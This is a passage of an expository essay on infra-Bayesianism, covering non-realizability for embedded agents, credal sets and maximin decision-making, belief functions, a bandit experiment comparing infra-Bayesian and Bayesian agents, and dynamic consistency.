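# Infra-Bayesianism for agents embedded in their environment: causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

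## Why an agent inside the world cannot hold the world among its hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis is a single probability distribution over what may happen, and the reasoner shifts probability among hypotheses as evidence comes in. Kosoy and Appel replace the single distribution with a set of distributions and judge each plan by the worst result the set allows. They had in mind agents that are part of the world they reason about, as every physical agent is. Such an agent is smaller than its world, and other things in that world may be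 able to predict it.

### Agents, environments and regret

The usual model of a learning agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward. At each step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The sequence of actions and observations is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history.

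*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Brittany Gelb, 2025) uses the example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a probability the bird doesn't know. That probability may depend on what the bird did before. For example, a lever could release seeds half the time if the bird pressed it last time, and always if it didn't.

A *reward* is a number that measures how good an observation is, for instance 1 for seeds and 0 for none. Where the process has no fixed end, later rewards count for less, and the agent's total is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) for some γ between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. A policy's *regret* in an environment is how much lower its expected total is than that of the best policy for that environment.

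A Bayesian agent does not know which environment it faces, so it gives each candidate a prior weight. Gelb gives an example with two candidates. In the first, going left on the first step leads to reward 1 forever and going right leads to reward 0 forever. In the second, the directions are swapped. An agent that gives them weights 0.4 and 0.6 expects 0.4 from going left and 0.6 from going right, so it goes right. It can then identify the true environment from a single observation, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of that observation under the candidate, and one of those probabilities is 0. But if left was the good direction, the agent's regret is 1 and nothing it does later can reduce it.

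In this example the truth was one of the two candidates. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is always among the agent's hypotheses, with some weight above zero; game theorists speak of a "grain of truth". Much of what makes Bayesian learning attractive rests on it. Under realizability the merging-of-opinions theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies, and the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities for as long as it keeps to its policy. (It may stay wrong about what would have happened under a different one.)

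### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took this scheme to its limit in an idealised agent named AIXI, whose hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can simulate. A program ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and simple environments start with most of it. To choose an action, AIXI considers every possible course of events, averages over the possible observations with its current weights, and assumes that it will pick the best action at each later step.

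No computer can run AIXI, because its sum over all programs is uncomputable. Every environment that AIXI considers is computable, so AIXI cannot occur in any of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such a player Alexei. Alexei can keep the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never needs to think about himself.

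Alexei and AIXI are both described under the assumption of a *Cartesian boundary*, meaning that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same parts as the rest of the world, which may contain copies of her, and her choice is itself a fact about that world. *Embedded agency* is the study of agents like Emmy.

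### The world is too big to be a hypothesis

Suppose Emmy tries to reason as AIXI does. A complete model of her world would include a complete model of her, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that this self-model would have to be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else. An argument about computation reaches the same conclusion. Kosoy (2017) observes in *Forecasting using incomplete models* that a forecaster that works with a collection of hypotheses needs more computation than any one of them. The forecaster's own behaviour is therefore more complex than any hypothesis in the collection, and so is any world that contains the forecaster. Kosoy also argued in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that an agent that hears a prediction of its own action can do the opposite.

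How much follows from this is disputed. A reader of Gelb's work objected that a learner need not be able to simulate a process to identify it. Suppose one function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and another gives the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner that only has to tell which one it faces can ask about a fully linked network of n points, for which the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Someone replied in the same discussion that the example was valid but contrived, and that realizability in the real world would require a collection of hypotheses that people can write down, that a machine can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. The reply seems right to me only as a claim about exact descriptions, which is the claim the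 rest of the theory needs.

A Bayesian agent keeps a guarantee on its predictions even without realizability. If a hypothesis has prior weight w, the agent's predictions never score more than log(1/w) below that hypothesis's, whatever the world does, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. AIXI thus predicts about as well as any computable predictor, even in a world that no program describes. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that without realizability, the weights on hypotheses may swing back and forth forever and the probabilities may be badly calibrated. They also note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as distinct from its predictions, all assume realizability.

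Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives a small example of how an agent can fail when its hypotheses leave out the true world. An agent watching a coin assumes that the flips are independent and have a fixed chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule then gives (h + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that the next flip is heads. In fact the flips come in runs that double in length, with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. After those 15 flips the agent has seen 10 tails and gives tails a probability of 11/17, about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are all heads. It then gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next 32 flips are all tails.

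More data make this agent more confident without improving its predictions. After 21 runs, some 2.1 million flips, it is more than 99% certain that the coin's chance of heads lies within 0.001 of 2/3, and the next 2.1 million flips all come up tails. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another, so the agent can't tell from updating that all of them are bad. A wrong set of hypotheses can also be fairly harmless. If heads and tails had alternated, the same agent would have settled on 1/2, a poor description but a stable one. Without realizability, there is no general guarantee about which of the two will happen.

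Some Bayesians have tried to restore realizability, mainly by using a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself, and answers at random wherever a definite answer would contradict itself. Wyeth and Hutter describe a version of AIXI with such an oracle that is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses can include worlds containing agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and has the agent predict its own actions together with its observations, with a grain of truth guaranteed. So self-reference alone does not make realizability impossible. But these agents still need unlimited computing power, and Kosoy objected on AXRP that the construction is fragile because the agents must agree beforehand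 on the oracle and on the kind of prior they use.

### Outcomes that depend on the policy

Embedding creates another difficulty when other parts of the world can read the agent's code, run a copy of it or learn its habits. What happens to the agent may then depend on what it *would* do in situations that have not arisen. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give the examples of human drivers who anticipate a self-driving car's style and users who adapt to what they know of a recommendation system. The classic case in philosophy is Newcomb's problem, where a predictor decides whether to put money in a box based on which boxes it expects the agent to take.

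An environment, as defined above, cannot represent this. Its probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action, so two agents that share both face the same probabilities, even if they would have acted differently in other situations. In a *policy-dependent environment*, the probabilities can also depend on how the agent would act in those other situations. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Bell and others on agents that learn the value of each action from experience. In such environments, these agents can settle only on policies that remain best once the predictors expect them, and they may never settle on the policy that earns the most.

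Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of non-realizability. If something in the world has a perfect model of the agent, the agent cannot have a perfect model of that thing, since it would then have a perfect model of itself. It still helps to distinguish the two difficulties, because no ordinary environment can express the rule "Pay the agent 1 if its policy would refuse a bribe", even though the rule is far simpler than the agent.

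Both difficulties appear in a thought experiment from Gelb's essay. It involves two yes-or-no questions, and the four combinations of answers are equally likely. A being called Omega knows the answers and can predict how its opponent will bet. Omega asks one of the questions, and the opponent may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian. He has one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his own answer does not influence any of them. Whichever question he hears, he gives at least one of the two replies a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 by betting. He therefore bets. But his intended answers to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time, and in every other case Omega can ask him one that he will get wrong.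 His average result is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book, meaning a series of bets that the bettor accepts as fair but that leave him with a sure loss. Bob might win a single round, but over many rounds a loss becomes almost certain. As a Bayesian, he can avoid this only by believing that his answer affects the facts or Omega's earlier choice.

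The argument depends on Omega's foresight. If Bob could answer by flipping a coin hidden from Omega, he would be right half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average. Diffractor and Vanessa don't build such a coin into the agent. They use deterministic policies and treat any source of randomness as part of the environment, where other parts may be able to read it or tamper with it.

### Credal sets and Murphy

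An agent that cannot describe its whole world may still know something about it. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0, with the odd-numbered bits left open. No single distribution can leave them open, because a distribution assigns a probability to every finite string of bits, including the odd positions. The hypothesis corresponds instead to the set of *all* distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0 with probability 1.

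This is a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member, and closed means that the limit of any convergent sequence of members is too. The set represents *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty over possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities. Each distribution in the set still describes ordinary chance.

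Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why the agent shouldn't average over the members and go on as a Bayesian. She answered that an average is again a single distribution, with definite forecasts for the odd bits, and that any such distribution the agent can work with is fairly easy to compute, while the odd bits may not be. In her words, "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

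To act on a credal set, the agent uses the *maximin rule* and picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across the members of the set is highest. Kosoy and Appel use the name *Murphy* for an imagined adversary who sees the policy and then picks the worst member. Under the hypothesis about even bits, a bet that pays 1 if bit 8 is 0 is worth 1. A bet that pays 1 if bit 7 is 0 is worth 0, since Murphy can make that bit a 1, and the opposite bet is also worth 0. A Bayesian's values for those two bets would have to add up to 1.

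The agent can hold several credal sets and give them prior weights, much as a Bayesian does with single distributions. Murphy picks the worst distribution in each set, and the agent averages the resulting expected payoffs using the prior weights. If the agent gives 0.9 to "the even bits are 0" and 0.1 to "the even bits are 1", a bet that pays 1 if bit 8 is 0 is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A Bayesian can sometimes learn a partial rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences in which each even bit copies the bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. AIXI's prior is based on Ray Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. Some programs stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next bit add up to less than 1, and it fails to learn the copying rule on some of these sequences. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to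 1 lets the mixture learn this rule and every other computable pattern of that sort. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the result to rules that only place bounds on the probabilities. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and uses the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else.

No real computer could run either predictor, and both results concern prediction. An agent that must act also needs to value outcomes that depend on the odd bits. The mixture gives those outcomes a value that nothing in the partial rule supports, while maximin gives a guarantee. Diffractor and Vanessa stress that this guarantee is a lower bound, and an agent whose world is not adversarial will usually do better. The guarantee is also less useful when the set is wide. If the set contains every distribution, the agent has no reason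 to prefer a bet on one bit to a bet on another. The true distribution must still lie in one of the agent's sets, but this is a much weaker form of realizability, which a world can meet by having one simple regularity.

Gelb's second character, Ingrid, faces Omega with a credal set containing every distribution in which the four combinations of answers are equally likely, however the answers are linked to the question Omega asks. If Ingrid plans to bet on both questions, Murphy picks the distribution in which Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever there is one, and her plan is worth −$0.475. Betting on only one question is worth −$0.50, because Omega can then ask that question exactly when her answer is wrong. Declining is worth 0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid declines. She can decide this without modeling how Omega works or believing that her answer changes the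 facts.

### Where the framework came from

Using sets of probability distributions and planning for the worst case both predate Kosoy and Appel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) traces doubts about exact degrees of belief to George Boole in 1854. The philosopher Isaac Levi named credal sets, and the statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) became a standard foundation for the subject. Aryal and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers working on robust decision processes have chosen policies against the worst of a set of models since at least 2005. Kosoy said on AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism, and that the new parts were the link to reinforcement learning theory and a more general kind of set.

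Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting used convex sets of distributions, which it called "incomplete models", and proved that, for any countable list of them, some forecaster converges with probability 1 to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. That forecaster makes predictions but does not act. In 2020 Appel set out to write up Kosoy's scattered notes on incomplete models for agents that act, and found that the mathematics did not quite work. Kosoy then found a version that did. By their own account, she originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while he wrote the text and filled in the proofs. One change was to replace sets of distributions with sets of a-measures, which also record value guaranteed elsewhere, so that the agent's choices after an observation agree with its earlier plans. Kosoy and Appel now recommend Gelb's 2025 series to newcomers because their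 own notation is out of date. In 2026 Aryal and colleagues built the first working implementation, for simple problems in which every round is the same.

Kosoy and Appel sort hypotheses into three types by how the agent may affect what happens. A causal hypothesis allows results to depend on the agent's actions, while leaving open which of a set of environments the agent is in. A pseudocausal hypothesis also allows results to depend on the agent's policy, because acting against a prediction makes the predicted course of events impossible. An acausal hypothesis allows results to depend on the policy in almost any way, including on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising.

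## A choice between two gambles with unknown odds: causal hypotheses

Aryal and colleagues tried their program on a problem that a simple causal hypothesis describes. In each round, the agent pulls one of a slot machine's two arms and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The probability of receiving 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. Both probabilities may change before every round. The agent doesn't know what changes them, and an opponent who has studied the agent's past choices could be doing so.

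Arm 1's expected reward may be as low as 0.3, while arm 2's is never below 0.4, so under the maximin rule the agent pulls arm 2. No other policy has a better guarantee, because the odds might stay at 0.3 and 0.4 forever, in which case no policy has an expected reward above 0.4 a round. The upper ends of the ranges don't affect the choice, so the agent would still pull arm 2 even if arm 1's probability of paying could be as high as 0.99.

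A Bayesian can't decide from the ranges alone, because even for a single round he needs an average value for each probability. He pulls arm 1 if his prior is concentrated near 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, but arm 2 if it is concentrated near 0.3 and 0.8. A prior spread evenly over all the permitted pairs of probabilities gives averages of 0.5 and 0.6, so he pulls arm 2, although arm 1 is better in about 28% of those pairs.

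Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme pair of odds. Always pulling arm 1 can lose 0.5 per round relative to the better arm, when the odds are 0.3 and 0.8. Always pulling arm 2 can lose at most 0.3, when the odds are 0.7 and 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore had lower worst-case regret. This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general, because the result depends on giving the Bayesian agent an unlucky prior. Aryal and colleagues say that an even prior would also have led it to choose arm 2. They argue that the Bayesian agent's choice depends on an extra assumption that the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need.

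The agent in this example never learns anything. Even if arm 1 paid off in 70% of a thousand rounds, the agent would keep pulling arm 2, because under its hypothesis past rounds carry no information about the next one. An opponent could make arm 1 look attractive and then cut its odds as soon as the agent switched. If the odds are stable, the agent misses out on substantial winnings by being this cautious. An agent can guard against that by also giving some prior weight to the hypothesis that the odds are fixed. According to Appel, such an agent in a similar betting problem would probably take the doubtful bet now and then, and stop if it kept losing.

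### From environments to belief functions

Each way of setting the odds is an environment. One environment keeps them at 0.3 and 0.4 forever. Another lowers arm 1 to 0.3 whenever the agent pulled it in the previous round. The agent's hypothesis is the set S of all environments that keep both probabilities within their ranges. Write E(U | π, e) for the expected total reward when policy π meets environment e. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value of

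V(π) = min over e ∈ S of E(U | π, e).

Since Murphy knows the policy in advance, he may allow high rewards early on if this lowers the agent's total reward. Suppose a policy starts with arm 2 and moves permanently to arm 1 after its first win. Murphy may do best by letting arm 2 pay well in the first round, since each later round on arm 1 can be worth as little as 0.3.

To work out V(π), the agent needs only the probability distributions over histories that π might face. A *belief function* Θ supplies these. For each policy π, it gives a set Θ(π) of possible distributions over the histories that π can produce. If π·e is the distribution that results when π meets e, the belief function of a set of environments is

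Θ(π) = {π·e : e ∈ S}.

In the full theory, the members of Θ(π) are a-measures, which also have a weight and a guaranteed value. In the examples here, every weight is 1 and every guaranteed value is 0.

Diffractor and Vanessa regard the belief function as more basic than the set of environments, because different sets of environments can have the same belief function. Suppose the agent takes a single action, 0 or 1, and then sees outcome A or outcome B. Its hypothesis contains two environments, "always A" and "always B". Adding a third environment, which gives A after action 0 and B after action 1, changes the set but not the belief function.

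| Environment | Outcome after action 0 | Outcome after action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A |
| Always B | B | B |
| Added environment | A | B |

An agent that takes either action might see A or B, whether or not the third environment is in the set. The third environment behaves like "always A" under one policy and like "always B" under the other. Detecting it would require running both policies in the same environment and comparing the results, but an agent has only one policy.

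The slot machine has the same feature. Suppose the agent discovers that arm 2's probability of paying is always exactly 0.1 above arm 1's. The belief function doesn't change, because arm 1 still pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.8, so each policy faces the same possibilities as before. The infra-Bayesian agent loses nothing by ignoring the discovery, since its best guarantee is 0.4 either way. A Bayesian would choose arm 2, which is now better in every round, and an agent that wanted to limit its regret could also use the discovery.

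The examples work only because the agent has no private coin, meaning one that Murphy can neither see nor influence. With such a coin, the agent could take action 0 on heads and action 1 on tails. Only the added environment would then always give A on heads and B on tails, so the agent could use this policy to detect it.

### Recovering the environments

Many belief functions do not come from any set of environments. Kosoy and Appel use *partial policies* to test whether a given belief function does. A partial policy specifies the agent's actions up to some point and leaves the rest open. It can stop earlier on one branch than on another, for instance by specifying the agent's action after a red light but not after a green light.

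An *outcome function* F assigns to each partial policy π one a-measure over the histories that π can produce. If π′ continues π, then cutting off the histories in F(π′) where π stops must give F(π). Suppose two policies differ only in what they do after a green light. Both continue the partial policy that is undefined after a green light, so F must give them the same probabilities for everything that follows a red light. An environment also has this property, because it has no access to the policy. Each outcome function is a weighted environment in another form, since it gives consistent results for every possible course of action.

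Condition C, the causality condition, says that every member of the belief function's sets belongs to some outcome function that the belief function allows throughout:

for every π and every M ∈ Θ(π), there is an outcome function F with F(π) = M and F(π′) ∈ Θ(π′) for every π′.

Here π and π′ range over all partial policies, including complete ones. So whatever might happen under one policy must be part of a single consistent account of what would happen under every policy.

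Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 1 shows that the environments can be recovered from Θ under this condition. Let S_Θ be the set of all weighted environments (λe, b), with weight λ and guaranteed value b, for which (λ(π·e), b) belongs to Θ(π) for every π. If Θ satisfies Condition C and its sets are nonempty, closed and convex, then S_Θ is also nonempty, closed and convex, and its belief function is Θ. Every member of Θ(π) is produced by an environment in S_Θ because, by Condition C, it lies on an outcome function, which corresponds to such an environment. S_Θ adds nothing to Θ, since an environment belongs to S_Θ only if everything it produces is already in Θ.

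Recovering environments from the belief function of a set of environments may produce a larger set than the original. In the example with outcomes A and B, adding all weighted averages of "always A" and "always B" makes the set convex. It then contains every environment in which B has the same probability p after either action. The recovered set contains every environment in which B has probability p after action 0 and probability q after action 1, for any p and q between 0 and 1. If p and q are plotted as coordinates, the recovered set is a whole square, while the original is only its diagonal. Under any policy, both sets allow the same probabilities of B.

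Kosoy and Appel require a belief function to have several more properties before they call it a hypothesis. Its behaviour over finite stretches of time must determine its behaviour over infinite histories, and vice versa. Changing the policy only in the very distant future must have only a slight effect on what can happen now. They also set the scale by requiring that the worst policy be worth 0 if every history has a total reward of 0, and that the best policy be worth 1 if every history has a total reward of 1.

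### A trap that may not be there

The agent choosing between two gambles with unknown odds had nothing to learn, but Aryal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which learning helps. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and a random draw at the start of each run decides which is which. The world is also either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm has some chance of a reward of −1,000, while the other arm carries no such risk.

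The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probability 1/2 to each arrangement of the arms, as a Bayesian would, but assigns no probabilities to "safe" and "risky". The Bayesian agents have the same beliefs about the arms and also start with a definite probability that the world is risky. Some are greedy, meaning they always take the action with the highest expected reward at the moment. Others use Thompson sampling, drawing one possible world at random from their current beliefs and doing what would be best there.

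The reported regrets are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of the −1,000 reward on each pull of the trap. Pulling the trap is then worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, which is 9.6 less than pulling the harmless arm. Let q be the agent's probability that arm 1 is the better-paying one. Before the first pull, arm 1 is worth 0.3 + 0.4q if the world is safe and 0.3 − 9.6q if it is risky. Murphy always chooses the risky world, so the infra-Bayesian agent looks for the arm that pays less. It pulls a random arm first, then learns from the rewards which arm pays less.

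The table gives regret added up over a whole run.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its initial probability of "risky" | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144.0 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960.0 | 65.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
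| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40.0 | 0.0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent ties with the greedy Bayesian that has the right prior. Both have a median regret of 9.6, which is the regret from a single pull of the trap. A Bayesian that starts out 99% sure that the world is safe does far worse. It keeps pulling the higher-reward arm until a reward of −1,000 corrects its belief, and in about a third of the runs it never receives one.

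When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent has a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls out of 100. The infra-Bayesian agent cannot correct itself, because it avoids the arm it would have to pull to find out that there is no trap.

Which agent is better therefore depends on how common traps are. Misplaced trust loses about 600 in a risky world and needless caution loses about 40 in a safe one, so caution is better on average if more than roughly one world in fifteen is risky. But a Bayesian who knew how common traps were could do this calculation too. The experiment favours the infra-Bayesian agent only when nobody has a good estimate of how common traps are and a wrong guess in one direction loses much more than a wrong guess in the other.

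The two kinds of agent differ only because of Knightian uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues also gave their agent a hypothesis with only one member, so that Murphy had nothing to choose, and ran it on four ordinary two-armed problems. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

One reader of the 2020 posts objected that planning for the worst case is unreasonable, because in the worst case a person has a stroke within the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about things it has no way to learn. Its prior covers many hypotheses, and one of them can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly.

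In the discussion below Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, a reader asked about a meteor that might kill the agent at any moment, and Appel made a related point. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to an ordinary slot-machine problem and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything might happen, including the meteor. Every policy has the same worst case under the meteor hypothesis, so it adds the same amount to each policy's value, and the agent plays the slot machine as if there were no meteor.

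The reader answered that some actions, such as saying goodbye to one's family, would keep their value even then. Suppose a day of gambling is worth 0.6 without a meteor and 0 with one, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.5 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. If the agent has no probabilities for the meteor, it compares the worst cases, 0 for gambling and 0.1 for goodbyes, and says goodbye. Appel accepted this. With the 95% and 5% weights, gambling is worth 0.57 and goodbyes are worth 0.48, so the agent gambles. The meteor hypothesis can then affect only decisions that sacrifice little if no meteor comes, such as whether to call one's parents.

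These replies move some of the difficulty into the prior. In the trap experiment, an agent that already knows which arm pays more might give weight w to the hypothesis that the world is safe, and 1 − w to the hypothesis that leaves its safety open. The better-paying arm is then worth 0.7w − 9.3(1 − w), which is more than 0.3 only if w is above 0.96. A Bayesian would need the same confidence in safety, so someone has to supply a number that the agent was supposed to do without. The exact number would matter less over a long life, in which the agent could pull the arm several hundred times to see whether it is a trap without losing much of its total reward.

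The essay *Knightian uncertainty* argues that maximin is reckless as well as timid. In its example, an agent called Perry doesn't know which of two boxes it will face. One box is strictly worse, so Perry plans for that one. Inside it, Perry opens the drawer with the higher expected value, even though that drawer loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. The essay concludes that Perry is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty and as much of a gambler as any Bayesian about the other, and it counts both as flaws. This also describes an infra-Bayesian agent, which averages over ordinary chances and protects only its *expected* reward. I don't think the gambling half of the complaint counts against infra-Bayesianism in particular. If the reward function understates how bad it is to lose $1,000, it should be corrected, and a Bayesian needs the same correction.

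Kosoy's main defence of worst-case reasoning is that it yields guarantees. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, a sufficiently patient agent will earn at least about as much as the best policy can secure under that hypothesis. David Matolcsi argued in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) that such a guarantee may be too weak to prevent foolish behaviour. He imagined an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It has no hypothesis about the rest of the world, so it expects the worst there. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. These surprises are worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so it can touch the stove and still earn as much as the guarantee requires.

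The guarantee permits this because it only sets a minimum for total reward. Suppose leaving the stove alone is worth 0.2 a day and the rest of the world might be worth nothing, so the agent is guaranteed 0.2 a day. If the rest of the world actually brings in 0.5 a day, the agent can burn its hand every day and still earn more than its guarantee.

Matolcsi called his own story somewhat unfair because the problem arises only if no hypothesis explains most of the good things that happen. A hypothesis that does explain them has a higher minimum. He considered adding hypotheses of the form "the rest of the world brings in at least x on average", but could not find a satisfactory period for the average. The world might alternate between longer and longer runs of good and bad luck, which would violate any such hypothesis with a fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life would make the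 hypothesis depend on how patient the agent is, which the definition of learning doesn't allow.

Kosoy answered that an agent that touches the stove is exploring. It is testing hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good, and no agent can learn without doing this. She said that chemists who played with strange substances may have looked just as foolish, but their work led to fertilisers and medicines. She also thought it natural to assume that a prior could be rich enough to explain most good fortune and simple enough to use, since deep learning shows that simple algorithms can do well across many domains. Matolcsi replied that his agent had already finished exploring the stove, and he still found it odd that a change in the weather could cancel the guarantee that the agent would leave the stove alone.

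Kosoy conceded that the guarantee doesn't rule out touching the stove, but she expected sensible learning algorithms to avoid it unless some plausible hypothesis recommended it. To exclude such behaviour, she first suggested a stronger requirement: the agent should settle on a policy that remains best when the hypothesis contains a little random noise. She soon withdrew it, because two hypotheses can both be true of the same world, one more detailed than the other, and there may be no single policy that is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be certain that doing so has no hidden benefit.

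So Matolcsi's objection remains a criticism of the guarantee, though he offered no algorithm that behaves like his agent. The excessive caution in the trap experiment, by contrast, came from a working program.

### Results that depend on the policy

A set of ordinary environments cannot express the earlier rule about refusing a bribe, whatever the prior. This can lower the agent's reward. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether someone offers the agent a bribe. On heads, the agent gets the offer and receives 0.2 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses. On tails, there is no offer, and the agent receives 1 if its policy would have refused a bribe and 0 if it would have accepted. The expected reward is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for refusing and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1 for accepting.

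This rule can be written directly as a belief function, with one distribution for each of the two policies, but that belief function violates Condition C. Both policies continue the partial policy that does not specify the response to a bribe. An outcome function would have to give them the same result after tails, but here one receives 1 and the other 0.

The closest hypothesis the agent can build from ordinary environments is a set of two, one that pays 1 after tails and one that pays 0. Refusing the bribe is then worth 0 in the worst case and accepting it is worth 0.1, so the agent accepts and gives up the 0.5 it could have had by refusing. Murphy sees the policy before he chooses an environment, so he could in principle reward an agent that refuses. But he picks the environment that pays 0 under both policies, because he incurs no penalty for treating an honest agent as a corrupt one.

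## A coin and two reward rules: why hypotheses become sets of a-measures

In the bribe problem, the agent chose its whole policy before it saw anything. An agent that updates its beliefs after an observation might no longer want to follow its plan. A Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, because the action that looked best in advance for a given observation still looks best afterwards. This property is called *dynamic consistency*, and an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of distributions can easily lose it. Diffractor and Vanessa use a small problem to show how this happens and what the agent has to remember to prevent it.

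The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". One of two reward rules applies, and the agent has no probabilities for them. Under COPY, it receives 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Expected reward under COPY | Expected reward under REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
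|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best policy under maximin is to say "tails" every time. After tails, this answer raises the reward under COPY and doesn't lower it under REVERSE HEADS. After heads, the two rules favour opposite answers, so the choice depends on the reward expected from the tails branch. That branch contributes 0.5 to the agent's expected reward under COPY but only 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Because the agent expects less from it under REVERSE HEADS, it says "tails" after heads too, which is the answer that rule favours.

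Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 under COPY and 1 under REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though before the flip it valued one of these plans twice as highly as the other.

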